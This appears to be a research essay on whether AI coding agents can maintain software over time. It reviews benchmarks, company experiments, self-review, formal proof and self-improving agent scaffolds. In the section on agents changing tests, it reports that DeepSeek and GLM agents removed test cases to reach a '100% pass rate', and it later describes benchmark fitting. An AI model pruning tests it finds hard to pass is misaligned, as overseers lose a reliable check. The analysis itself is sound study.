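Agents in FeatureArc removed so few mistakes mainly because they didn't notice them. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error. In the other 50 stages it did, and it repaired the error in 34. If we treat each stage after a failed one as one chance to remove a fault, *r* is about 3.5%. If agents noticed every error and repaired the same share of those they noticed, *r* would rise to 68%, though the errors they did notice were probably easier than average.

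The agents' own tests gave little warning of faults. Wang and colleagues found that stages passed the hidden tests of new behaviour 52.7% of the time when the agent's last test run had passed, and 45.2% of the time when that run had failed. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failed test, the agent attributed the failure to something unrelated or older, but it had checked this by running the test on the earlier code in only 23 of those 321 stages.

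A real project would usually give agents more information about faults. The payroll program's test suite would block some of the bad changes, the team could roll others back, and an employee whose pension contribution was wrong would complain. FeatureArc deliberately left all of this out. Agents could inspect their code and run their own tests, but nobody told them when a stage had failed or restored the earlier code. SlopCodeBench was harsher in one respect, because agents also lost their memory of the conversation at each checkpoint and had only the files to work from. In SWE-Milestone, the researchers tested copies of the code separately while the agent continued with the next milestone.

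These designs are reasonable for testing what agents do when nobody checks their work, which matters if people are to step back completely. They probably underestimate how well agents would do in a project with good tests and attentive users. Researchers could repeat FeatureArc and tell the agent after each stage whether it had passed. If most of the gap closed, the main limit would be agents' ability to detect their mistakes. If agents still left their mistakes in place, repair would be a larger problem than it appears from the 34 successes out of 50.

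*Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) reports that repair agents fixed every defect the testing system detected in a compiler written by coding agents. This is encouraging, but the repair agents had unusual help. The testing system produced records designed to help them locate each defect. Much of the compiler's work also came with certificates that a program could check, which are not available for questions such as whether a payroll program should give contractors a bonus.

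SWE-CI comes closest to a normal project, since the agents received test results as they worked. Chen and colleagues took 100 stretches of project history, averaging 233 days and 71 commits, and had agents develop the old version toward the new one in up to 20 rounds. At the start of each round, an architect agent received the tests that the new version should pass but the current code did not. It wrote up to five requirements, and a programmer agent changed the code to meet them. Neither agent could run tests itself, so the programmer might learn of a regression only in a later round.

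Most of the 20 models completed fewer than a quarter of the tasks without causing a regression, while two Claude Opus models managed more than half. A model that breaks something in about 7% of rounds has a 25% chance of getting through 20 rounds without a regression. That rate isn't terrible, especially since the agents couldn't run the tests, and it includes regressions they later repaired. There was also no clear sign of runaway decay. Over the rounds, regressions tended to become more frequent for 12 of the 20 models but smaller for 11.

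Newer models also did better than older ones from the same company in every case, and the gains were largest among models released since the start of 2026. Chen and colleagues used a score that can give more weight to later rounds, so the improvement doesn't come only from better first attempts. In FeatureArc, however, even Claude Opus 5.5 missed 95.2% of its earlier failures, about the same as the average agent. Models seem to be improving faster at avoiding mistakes than at finding old ones, although a single comparison between models can't establish a trend.

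The 233 days in SWE-CI are also less impressive than they sound, because they are the time the human developers took, and the agents only had to reach a fixed target. Chen and colleagues chose periods in which the project's libraries did not change, so the agents never had to handle an upgrade like the one that broke js-wacz.

### Quality and reverts in real projects

Companies that have adopted agents provide feedback that most of the benchmarks lack. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. After ten months, the company had almost reached its target and was labelling about 90% of pull requests as written by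 AI.

The rates of reverts and of fixes after merging stayed flat as agents wrote more and more of the code. Both should have risen if agents' mistakes had been making later changes much worse, so this is probably the best field evidence against rapid decay. But the number of changes nearly doubled, so there were still more bad changes in total for people or software to find.

Reviewers may not have been looking as hard as before. Each one handled about twice as many pull requests, automated review came to cover more pull requests than human review, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Undetected faults don't lead to reverts. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar loss of attention in a much larger collection, with at least 54,000 merged pull requests per quarter. Human reviewers there wrote fewer comments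 per thousand lines, whether or not the changes used AI.

He and colleagues also found that the company's gain in output was concentrated in newer code, with hardly any in the older repositories, where maintenance tends to be hardest. They don't establish why, but the finding suggests that results from young codebases may not hold for old ones.

How often open-source projects revert an agent's changes depends on the agent. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, examined 33,596 pull requests by five commercial agents and 4,027 by people, and followed the merged ones for 90 days. Projects reverted 6.1% of changes by OpenAI's Codex, 11.5% of those by people and 14.5% of those by Cognition's Devin. The rates for GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code did not differ significantly from the human rate. No agent's changes needed more follow-up work per line than people's did.

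Agents and people probably didn't get the same tasks. If maintainers gave Codex small, well-defined jobs, its low revert rate partly reflects those jobs. Kraishan identified reverts from the messages of later commits to the file that each pull request had changed most, so some may have reversed a different change to the same file. The pull requests date from before August 2025, when agents were weaker. Ninety days is also long enough to catch careless mistakes but not the slow growth of technical debt.

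The main field evidence for that kind of growth comes from an earlier study, also involving He, of open-source projects that adopted the editor Cursor. According to the summary in *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026), the projects produced code much faster at first, but the gain faded. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%, and both increases lasted. The decline in quality then slowed later work. This feedback could make faults build up at an accelerating rate, although here the observed effect was slower work, not a growing number of bugs. The study also looked at developers using an editor, so agents that clean up regularly might do better, and unsupervised agents might do worse.

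However, He and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which developers had no more trouble extending code that others had written with AI than code written without it. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026) describes a plan to track the technical debt from agents' changes across successive releases, using a pool of up to 628,000 issue tickets, but it has no results yet.

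## Whether agents can judge their own changes

The agents in FeatureArc repaired few of their mistakes because they rarely noticed them. If nobody supervises the payroll program, its agents need a reliable way to tell whether a change is good before other code depends on it. Human teams judge changes using tests, colleagues and users. When agents write the code, the tests and the reviews, most of that judgement comes from one source, the agents themselves.

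### When the code and the tests share a mistake

Suppose overtime starts after 40 hours in a week, but an agent misreads the rule as eight hours in a day. It writes the calculation that way and adds a test in which someone works ten hours on Monday and no other hours that week. The test checks for two hours of overtime, and it passes. If a later agent reads the rule correctly and fixes the calculation, the test will fail, and that agent may then undo its fix.

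An agent's own tests can catch slips, such as a forgotten case or the wrong variable, but they are much worse at catching misunderstandings, because the agent may repeat those in the tests. Suppose 90% of an agent's changes are good, and tests written by somebody else would miss 5% of the bad ones. About 0.6% of accepted changes would then be bad. If the agent writes the tests itself and repeats its mistake in them half the time, the tests would miss 52.5% of the bad changes, and 5.5% of accepted changes would be bad.

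A second agent could review the first agent's changes, but programmers who work separately can still make the same mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. In a million tests, multiple versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Two copies of one model have the same training, so they probably make even more of the same mistakes than two students do.

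An external check avoids this problem if it comes from somebody who didn't make the mistake, but few programs have good external checks. Compilers can be compared with older compilers, and browsers can be checked against long written standards. This is probably one reason researchers keep asking agents to build compilers and browsers, and it means success with them may not carry over to other programs, such as payroll software.

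### How EvoX Genesis accepts a change

The fullest record of agents judging each other's work comes from EvoX Genesis, a system developed at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University. Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution*, used it for several large projects, most of them in August 2026. Its agents are short-lived, and only the project lasts. A change goes through roughly these steps:

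1. An agent starts from an accepted version of the project and one folder in it. It can read the whole repository but may change only its own folder.
2. If the job is large, the agent acts as a manager and gives parts of it to new agents in subfolders, which can divide the work again.
3. An agent at the bottom writes and tests the code in a separate copy of the project, then returns the change with a report.
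4. The manager that assigned the job reviews the change, using compiler messages, test results and checks that the agent stayed in its folder. It accepts the change, asks for improvements or rejects it.
5. An accepted change becomes part of the next version. The agent's conversation disappears.

Later agents inherit the code, the tests and, in many folders, a file that describes what the code there must do. Genesis builds each new agent's instructions from these files, starting at the top of the repository and ending at the agent's folder. This method resembles the one OpenAI's team uses, but has a stricter chain of approval.

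The managers are agents too, and in the main runs they used the same model as the agents they reviewed, so their approval is not an external check. They caught some obvious mistakes. For example, one manager removed a generated file of 74,107 lines three seconds after an agent committed it by accident. But in the compiler project below, only five of 1,015 traceable agent sessions produced work that never went into the project, while 929 contributed changes that stayed in its history. We can't tell whether managers were lenient or asked for many improvements before accepting work, because the archive lacks the agents' conversations. Staying in the history is also weak evidence of quality, since a change counts even if a later agent rewrote every line.

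### A C compiler in five days

In the largest experiment, Genesis used DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive model, to build a C compiler from a repository that contained only two configuration files. After 123.4 hours and 1,019 recorded sessions, the compiler had 219,676 lines of Rust, and using the model had cost $44.38.

The human operators chose the programming language, the general organization of the compiler, the processors it had to support and the commands it had to accept. They also chose the outside test suites and limited how far agents could delegate. In general, Huang and colleagues' operators set milestones and started each new phase of a project. The compiler had two phases, and the second began after about 24 hours with a summary of what was missing. Within a phase, the agents divided the work, wrote the code and decided which changes to accept.

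The most informative check used Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. The agents' compiler and Clang, an established compiler, both translated each program, and the two results had to print the same checksum. Clang served as the external check, so nobody had to know the right answer in advance. Huang and colleagues report three rounds on the same 100 programs:

| Round | Passed | Would not compile | Compiled wrongly | Too slow under both compilers |
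|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 61 | 29 | 6 | 4 |
| After repairs | 93 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| After a later revision | 93 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

The six programs that compiled wrongly were the most serious failures, because their users would have received wrong answers without a warning. Agents repaired all six without breaking any of the 61 programs that already worked, and a later revision didn't undo the repairs. Maintenance requires repairs like these. The result is better than most benchmark results for agents left to find their own mistakes, although the agents here had a much better check.

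The agents knew which programs had failed, though, and could have fixed only the faults those programs revealed. A hundred new programs would have tested this. The researchers also took the compiler's test results from records the agents had left in the repository. One later revision within a five-day project is little evidence of how the hundredth revision would go, or whether a repair would keep working for years.

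The compiler passed all 220 cases in another outside suite and 32 of 36 programs from the LLVM compiler project. It also compiled the database SQLite, and the compiled version answered some queries, although nobody ran SQLite's own test suite on it.

### When agents can change the tests

Huang and colleagues also examined whether a different model could take over a project. They used a second compiler, which a model called GLM 5.2 had built separately. A group of GLM agents continued work on this compiler, and a group of DeepSeek agents continued work on an identical copy. Neither group had access to the earlier conversations. Both received the same short instruction to finish the remaining work and "achieve 100% pass rate".

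Both groups took over the work without trouble. The DeepSeek agents finished in 17 hours for about $7, and their compiler passed all 1,820 of its cases from the LLVM test suite. The GLM agents took 22 hours and about $168, and their compiler passed 1,445 of 1,448. The compiler had passed 1,558 of 1,870 (83.3%) at the start.

The totals differ because both groups changed which tests counted. Some changes to the tests were clearly right. An audit found that the test runner had mishandled a line ending and so rejected 190 correct results. With those restored, the original compiler passed 1,748 of 1,870 cases, or 93.5%. More than half of the apparent improvement to 100% came from repairing the test runner instead of the compiler.

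The DeepSeek agents then removed 50 test cases. Two were helper programs that should never have counted as tests, some were for a different kind of processor, and others used features that the compiler didn't support. Even if the compiler would have failed all 50, it would have passed 97.3% of the original set, so the agents probably did improve it. But it reached 100% partly because agents decided what it didn't have to do. The GLM agents' test set was even smaller.

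The agents documented these exclusions, and there is no sign that they meant to deceive anybody. Letting agents change the tests is still risky. An agent that maintains a payroll program must be able to correct a wrong test, or the overtime mistake above would never be fixed. But if it can also remove a correct test that it finds hard to pass, the test suite no longer limits it. Agents could propose changes to tests for somebody else to approve, or developers could keep a second set of tests that agents cannot access, as StrongDM does with its scenarios.

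### Checks that cover only part of the job

In another Genesis project, agents wrote a renderer for WebGL, the standard that browsers use for 3D graphics. It was tested on an official collection of 2,019 test pages. In three complete runs over about three days, the renderer passed 1,954, then 1,996, then 2,017 pages. Between the first two runs, agents fixed 39 pages in the part of the collection for the newer version of WebGL but broke five that had worked, all of which they later repaired. The two pages that still failed also failed in ordinary browsers.

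Breaking one page for every eight repaired is tolerable if somebody reruns all the pages, because that reveals the new failures. If agents had rerun only the 39 pages they were trying to fix, they would have seen the repairs but missed the pages they had broken.

The renderer did worse on complete scenes, where users see the combined result of many rules that the official suite checks one by one. It passed 99.9% of the official tests, but drew only 16 of 38 selected scenes from a popular graphics library closely enough to pass a strict pixel comparison. Some of these failures weren't caused by the renderer, since ordinary browser output also failed to match the reference image in a few scenes. With a second library and looser limits, the renderer passed 13 of 16.

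The researchers found a weaker check when Genesis translated parts of MESA, a program that astronomers use to model stars, from Fortran to Rust. One test added up the amounts of three substances after a simulated reaction and compared the total with the original program's. The total stays constant in any reaction that conserves mass, so a solver could get every individual amount wrong and still pass. The project also tested the individual amounts, and those tests passed. In a separate comparison, a small disagreement came from the original Fortran code, which used less precise arithmetic in one place. An agent that simply copied the original would have kept this error.

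Huang and colleagues ran each of these experiments only once and had no comparison group without manager review, so we don't know how much the review contributed or whether a second run would have gone as well.

### Anthropic's compiler

Six months before the Genesis experiments, Anthropic published its own attempt at a C compiler, which is a useful comparison because a person kept improving the checks during the project. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini reports that 16 agents wrote 100,000 lines of Rust over two weeks, in nearly 2,000 sessions costing just under $20,000. With no manager agent, each agent picked the next obvious problem, and lock files stopped two of them from choosing the same one. The compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three kinds of processor.

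Nicholas Carlini, the researcher who ran the project, spent most of his effort on the tests and other feedback. He found good compiler test suites, wrote scripts to build well-known programs, and watched for the agents' typical mistakes so he could design tests to catch them. He wanted the tests to be nearly perfect, because otherwise the agents would solve the wrong problem.

The Linux kernel either worked or didn't, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug and overwrote each other's repairs. Carlini used GCC as the external check. A script compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with the agents' compiler and the rest with GCC. If the kernel worked, the agents' compiler had probably handled its files correctly. If it failed, the script switched some of those files back to GCC and tried again. Halving the number of suspect files each time finds one bad file among 4,000 in about 12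 builds. Different agents could then work on different files, though some faults appeared only when the agents' compiler had compiled both files of a particular pair.

Progress stalled near the end. New features and repairs often broke working code, so Carlini added a continuous integration pipeline that enforced the tests more strictly. He tried hard to fix several other limitations but couldn't. The agents' compiler never produced a small enough version of the code that starts Linux on older-style x86 processors. Linux limits that code to 32 kilobytes, and theirs took more than 60, so the compiler called GCC for that step. The programs it compiled also ran more slowly than those GCC compiled with all optimizations off. Carlini concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of its model, Claude Opus 4.6.

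Compiler specialists had mixed views of the code. Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* (2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created LLVM and Clang, was generally impressed but thought that design and stewardship would matter more as AI automates the writing of code. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) found features that a compiler of this size hardly needs, such as calculating sums with decimal fractions before the program runs. These features rarely help and add code that can be wrong, and tests don't usually detect unnecessary code.

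It isn't clear that anybody maintained the compiler afterwards. Carlini planned to let Claude keep working on it for some days, and the README in Anthropic's *CCC — Claude's C Compiler* lists a built-in assembler and linker, both still buggy when he wrote his report. The software vendor remio claims in a blog post that the repository then received little or no maintenance because AI-written code is unmaintainable. Even if the repository was neglected, that doesn't show the code was unmaintainable. Carlini built the compiler to test a model, GCC was better at the job, and few people had a reason to maintain the new one.

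### Cursor's browser

The company behind the Cursor editor ran a larger experiment with much weaker checks. In January 2026, Lin reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that hundreds of agents had worked on a web browser for close to a week and written over a million lines of code. Planning agents created tasks, worker agents carried them out, and at the end of each cycle a judge agent decided whether to continue.

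Wilson Lin, the engineer who ran the project, described the external checks in an interview, *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026). The repository included the official standards for web pages, and agents compared screenshots of their pages with reference images. The Rust compiler caught many errors before the program ran. But Lin didn't require the code to compile before every commit, because with so many agents at work, one typing error could hold them all up. He let small errors through and relied on other agents to fix them. He said the error rate stayed steady.

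In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, the pseudonymous programmer embedding-shapes (2026) went through about 100 recent commits and couldn't find one that compiled cleanly. The latest version produced 34 errors. This finding and Lin's account of a steady error rate can both be true. A steady rate would suggest that the code isn't decaying, but a single compile error stops the whole browser from building. If a program has five compile errors on average, and they come and go independently, it will have none only about 0.7% of the time. Lin's account gives no counts of errors over time that would confirm the steady rate.

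Within days of the criticism, Cursor had added build instructions, and Willison reported in a post with the same title as Lin's that he had got the browser running, with some visible faults. When Lin demonstrated it that week, it could display Wikipedia and CNN, rather slowly. It couldn't run JavaScript, because an agent had switched JavaScript off while others were still writing the engine for it.

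In February Lin gave a fuller account, *Towards self-driving codebases*, which shares its title with Robinson's essay. By then his team had removed the judge agent because the other agents were reasonably good at following instructions to the end. It had also removed an agent that checked the quality of all incoming work, because hundreds of workers had to wait for it. People made many of the important corrections between runs. When they noticed that agents were implementing obscure features nobody used and that the browser was too slow, they rewrote the instructions.

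The first version of the browser was simple and lacked JavaScript, and its structure was unsuited to a full browser. Lin blames his original instructions for this. A later run reorganized the code into many separate parts, which left the project badly broken for a while, but the agents got it working again within a few days. This recovery is some evidence against the view that agents always make a damaged program worse, though Lin gives no measurements of how broken it was.

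Cursor never meant for anyone to depend on the browser. Jonas Nelle, another of its engineers, told Fortune (2026) that he wouldn't delete Chrome for it. The project had lasted about three weeks at the time of Lin's interview, so it had no users whose complaints could serve as a check and no period of routine maintenance to study.

### Would maintainers accept changes that pass the tests?

In each of these projects, a change that passed the tests generally counted as good. METR has compared this standard with the judgement of people who maintain software. In August 2025 it published a small study in which an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on 18 real tasks from open-source projects. The agent's changes passed the projects' tests in 38% of cases, but none was ready to merge without further work. Typical problems were missing tests, poor documentation and code that didn't meet the project's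 standards.

METR followed this in March 2026 with a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real problems from Python projects that uses hidden tests to check whether an agent has solved each one. Four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 changes by AI systems and said whether they would merge them. They also reviewed 47 changes by people that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of those. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with a rate of 34% would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that had passed the tests.

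Some of the rejected changes didn't solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written. A payroll program could keep working after many badly written changes, but each would add a little technical debt, which the test suite doesn't measure. If agents merge whatever passes the tests, they will therefore accept a good deal of code that an experienced maintainer would send back.

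The study leaves open whether the agents could have written acceptable code under other conditions. They had a single attempt and no chance to respond to comments, which human contributors normally get. The models dated from mid-2024 to 2025, and newer ones may do better. The 68% baseline suggests that human review is also a fairly noisy check, since maintainers turned down about a third of the changes that their own projects had once accepted.

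### Rice's theorem

The American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in a 1953 paper that no program can correctly determine, for every change to every piece of software, whether the result works. His proof covers any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack. No single method can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether it has that property.

The proof is short enough to sketch using a payroll program as an example. Suppose a checker could always decide whether a program pays the staff correctly.

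1. Take any other program, *P*. It might search through the even numbers for one that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one.
2. Write a new program that first runs *P*, ignores its result, and then runs a payroll program known to be right.
3. If *P* eventually stops, the new program pays everybody correctly. If *P* runs forever, nobody gets paid.
4. The checker's verdict on the new program therefore reveals whether *P* stops.

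Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no method can decide for every program whether it stops, so the checker can't exist. (Strictly, the theorem is about computers with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, but far too many for anybody to check them all.)

The theorem doesn't prove that software can't maintain itself, though some people read it that way. It applies to people too, since a computer could carry out any step-by-step method that an engineer could follow. Human insight may be more than a method, but programmers often misjudge programs, and nobody has shown that their insight can decide every case. They have still kept software working for decades without a general checker.

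The theorem also applies only to checkers that give a definite answer for every program. A useful checker can return "unknown" for some programs, and a team can reject every change that gets this result. Rust's compiler similarly rejects code that it can't prove is memory-safe, even though some of that code would have been harmless. Agents write the programs themselves, so they can keep to forms that a checker can handle, and nobody needs them to maintain the program that searches for primes.

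### What formal proof can and can't check

For a particular program, it is often possible to prove that it does what a specification requires. Suppose a company shares a bonus pool of *B* cents among *n* employees. The specification has two requirements: the payments must add up to exactly *B*, and no two may differ by more than a cent. The program gives everybody *B*/*n* cents, rounded down to a whole number *k*, and gives one extra cent to the first *s* people on the list, where *s* is what remains after the division. The payments then add up to

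*nk* + *s* = *B*,

and each is either *k* or *k* + 1. This holds for every pool and every number of employees. A test suite could check only the cases that somebody had thought of.

In formal verification, an engineer or an agent writes such an argument in a precise language, and a small program called a proof checker examines every step. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof. If the checker is sound, it will reject every faulty proof, even if an agent submits a thousand of them. This brings the share of bad changes that are accepted close to zero for the properties in the specification. Formal verification also suits maintenance, because a later change that breaks the program also breaks its proof, so the checker can block the change immediately.

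There is good evidence that this works on real software. In 2011 the developers of Csmith reported that they had used it to find more than 325 previously unknown bugs in C compilers. They also tested CompCert, a compiler that Xavier Leroy and his colleagues had largely proved correct, for about six years of processor time. Every other compiler they tested had translated some programs wrongly. In CompCert they found some bugs in the unproved parts, but no wrong translations in the proved core.

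The main obstacle has been the amount of work. The proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C, took around 20 person-years. Agents could greatly reduce this work because proof writing suits them unusually well. They can try as many times as needed, and the checker shows exactly where each attempt fails.

The specification itself can still be wrong or incomplete. If we required a sorting program only to return its list in order, a program that always returned an empty list would meet that requirement. The bonus specification doesn't define who belongs on the list, so the proof would be valid whether the program included the contractors or left them out. An agent that misread the agreement with the staff could write its mistake into the specification and then prove that the program followed the specification.

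Someone checking the bonus program would only have to read the two requirements, not all the code. This saves a lot of reading for compilers and arithmetic. For payroll as a whole, the specification would have to express tax law, employment contracts and whatever the company has agreed with its staff, and it would have to change whenever they did. If the specification were out of date, the program could still be proved to meet it.

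## Whether agents can improve the programs and models they run on

An agent that maintains a payroll program can also work on itself. It can edit its scaffold, the program that runs the model, while the model's weights stay fixed. AI systems can also help train the model that will replace them. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes scaffold changes as faster and easier to reverse, and model changes as slower but more stable.

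Improving the program or the model an agent runs on could help with maintenance, because a better agent might repair what earlier agents broke. But an agent that damages the program it runs on will also be worse at later edits, including any meant to undo the damage.

### Proving that a change will help

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. It would work roughly like this:

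1. Its designers give it a starting program, a measure of success, and axioms that describe its hardware, its own code and its surroundings.
2. One part of the program does its ordinary work while another searches through possible proofs.
3. The search looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it now has a higher expected payoff than searching for longer.
4. If it finds such a proof, the machine switches. The new program may differ in every part, including the part that searches for proofs.

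Because the machine compares switching with further search, it would reject a small improvement that prevented a larger one later. However, its guarantee depends on its axioms being correct.

CompCert's developers could prove their compiler correct because they had a precise definition of what a C program does. To prove that a new search tool would improve it, an agent would have to show that the tool will lead a neural network to make better changes to the payroll program, and nobody knows how to prove that. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls such proofs impossible in practice and notes that a testing tool designed for one setup may confuse an agent in another.

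### Löb's theorem and trust in successors

Even a system that could prove such things would have trouble approving a successor as strong as itself, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let *T* be a consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and let *P* be any statement in it. If *T* can prove "if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true", then *T* can already prove *P*.

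This is surprising, because "if I have a proof of it, it's true" sounds like something a sound system should be able to say about any statement. According to the theorem, *T* can say it only about statements that it can prove anyway. The proof is short:

1. Construct a statement *S* that means "if *T* proves *S*, then *P*". Gödel's method for making statements refer to themselves allows this.
2. If *T* proves *S*, it can also prove that it proves *S*. Putting the two together, it proves *P*. *T* can follow this reasoning itself, so it proves "if *T* proves *S*, then *T* proves *P*".
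3. We assumed that *T* proves "if *T* proves *P*, then *P*". It can therefore prove "if *T* proves *S*, then *P*", which is just *S*.
4. Since *T* proves *S*, it also proves *P*, by the second step.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied this to self-modifying agents in a 2013 paper on what they called the Löbian obstacle. Suppose an agent changes the payroll program only after proving in *T* that the change is safe, and it wants to hand over to a successor that searches faster but uses the same system and rule. The agent knows that the successor will make only changes that *T* proves safe. To conclude that those changes are safe, it must also prove, for each one, "if *T* proves this change safe, then it is safe". By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only for changes it can already prove safe itself. It would therefore have to check all of its successor's work in advance, which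 would leave little reason to have a successor.

The agent could approve a successor that used a weaker system that *T* can prove sound. That successor could approve only a still weaker one, so a chain of a hundred handovers would have to start with a system a hundred levels above the last, and the last agent could approve no successor. Von Neumann's machines decline in a similar way when they are below his complexity threshold. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offered some partial solutions.

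The obstacle matters less for maintenance than it may seem, because a company could leave one small proof checker in place and require every agent to submit changes to it. Nobody would then have to prove that the next agent is trustworthy. The company would still have to take the checker's own logic on trust, as people do with their own reasoning.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with a test. Programs had been able to modify themselves long before this. In the early 1980s Douglas Lenat's EURISKO rewrote its own rules of thumb, but Ren and colleagues describe how heavily it depended on its user to interpret the results and remove unproductive rules. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a benchmark does that job:

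1. An archive starts with one simple agent. It has a model with fixed weights, a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and editing whole files.
2. The system chooses a parent from the archive. A high score raises an agent's chances and having many working children lowers them, but every agent keeps some chance.
3. The parent studies the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes one new feature and adds it to a copy of its code.
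4. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks. If it can no longer edit code, the system discards it. Otherwise it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent, and the more promising agents attempt further tasks.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks it attempted from SWE-bench Verified, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, a set of mostly single-file tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had added tools for viewing selected lines and replacing short pieces of text. They had also started making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best, so some of the gain came from using more computing power per task.

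Two comparisons suggest that the method mattered. Progress soon slowed when the original agent made all the edits. When the system kept only the latest working agent, one bad edit made later improvements harder. The archive let the system build on agents that had scored lower than their parents, including two of the best agent's ancestors. An archive is also useful for maintenance, since an agent that breaks its scaffold needs an older version to go back to.

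The machine's agents could not edit the human-written rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and the resulting agent still performed worse than the best commercial agents of 2025.

### What testing gives up

A test can't guarantee that a change helps. If an agent's true success rate is 50%, its score on 60 tasks will usually fall between 37% and 63%, so a small improvement is hard to distinguish from luck. Rare faults are even harder to detect. If an edit causes the agent to delete a needed file in one job out of 200, a 60-task test would miss the fault 74% of the time.

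Choosing the agent with the highest of many noisy scores also favors lucky agents. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but 30.7% on the whole benchmark. The starting agent scored about 14% on both, so almost a third of the apparent gain disappeared on the whole benchmark.

The agents also improved only at what the benchmark measured. Zhang and colleagues assumed that an agent that solves more coding tasks will be better at editing itself, which is plausible because editing its own code is a coding task. But the benchmark doesn't measure whether the scaffold's code is still easy to change after 80 edits, which would matter to a later maintainer.

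### The methods of 2026

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) describes a system meant to give agents better evidence for each edit. Earlier systems usually planned an edit from a single failed task. This one can also compare an agent's attempts at different tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task.

If an agent fails a task about dates, the cause could be almost anything. If it also fails an unrelated task about bank exports, and both times it overlooked the end of a long error message, the common cause is much easier to find. Liu and colleagues formalize this in a simplified model in which each task needs certain parts of the scaffold to work. If a scaffold has 50 parts and each task needs ten, a single failure could come from any of ten parts. Two tasks that fail because of the same part have, on average, fewer than three parts in common.

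With a small Qwen model, their method raised the score on 60 Polyglot tasks from 50.8% to 93.2%. The Huxley–Gödel Machine, an earlier successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, reached 77.9% with the same number of tests. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the lead was only three tasks (78.3% to 73.3%).

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, November 2026) describes ELITE, a method that uses no benchmark tasks during the search for improvements. In each round, the agent proposes seven improvements to its own code and builds each one separately from the same starting version. The model then reads the seven resulting versions, decides which parts fit together and writes a new agent that combines them. In one round, the new agent combined one version's ability to read a command's complete output with another's ability to report whether the command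 had failed.

ELITE still uses scripts to check that the new agent's code compiles, loads and has the necessary interfaces, and to try out its main functions. If the new agent fails, ELITE keeps the old one. Without these checks, the final agents did slightly worse than the starting agent on SWE-bench Pro and much worse on the other two benchmarks.

The table gives the percentage of tasks solved with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, averaged over three runs of each method. The two older methods used the SWE-bench Pro tasks to guide their search. None of the methods used the other two benchmarks for this purpose.

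| | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 |
| Huxley–Gödel Machine | 88.3 | 65.3 | 64.7 |
| ELITE | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 |

ELITE took about five hours and $8 per run, compared with 43 hours and $45 for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

### Do the gains carry over and continue?

The table is good evidence of benchmark fitting. The older methods gained more than 26 points on the tasks that guided their search and almost nothing elsewhere. A variant of ELITE that chose the highest-scoring of the seven versions in each round scored higher than ordinary ELITE on SWE-bench Pro, at 91.7%, but lower on the other two benchmarks.

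Other results are more favorable to searching with a benchmark. With a Qwen model, the older methods gained several points on SWE-bench Verified, though each was run only once. An agent that Liu and colleagues evolved on Polyglot improved from 16.7% to 26.7% on SWE-bench Pro. In the original 2025 experiment, the agent evolved on SWE-bench doubled its Polyglot score to 28.9%. That agent started with very crude tools, so its first improvements may have been useful for almost any task. Later improvements may depend more on the peculiarities of one benchmark, but nobody has tested this directly.

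Gains carry over better from one model to another. When Zhang and colleagues put the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet into their evolved scaffold, it solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% in the original scaffold. A company that replaced its model could therefore keep much of its agents' work on the scaffold.

The gains from successive updates seem to shrink, at least sometimes. In the one ELITE run that Ren and colleagues traced in detail, the first accepted update raised the score from 60.0% to 81.7%. Four more updates added only five points, and two of them made the agent worse. Progress was steadier with Claude Opus 5.5 and a more established scaffold. The first accepted update raised the score from 71.7% to 73.3%, the third brought it to 80.0% and the sixth to 83.3%. Each run had only ten rounds, and an agent that already solves most of the 60 tasks has little room to improve,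 so these results can't show where progress would end.

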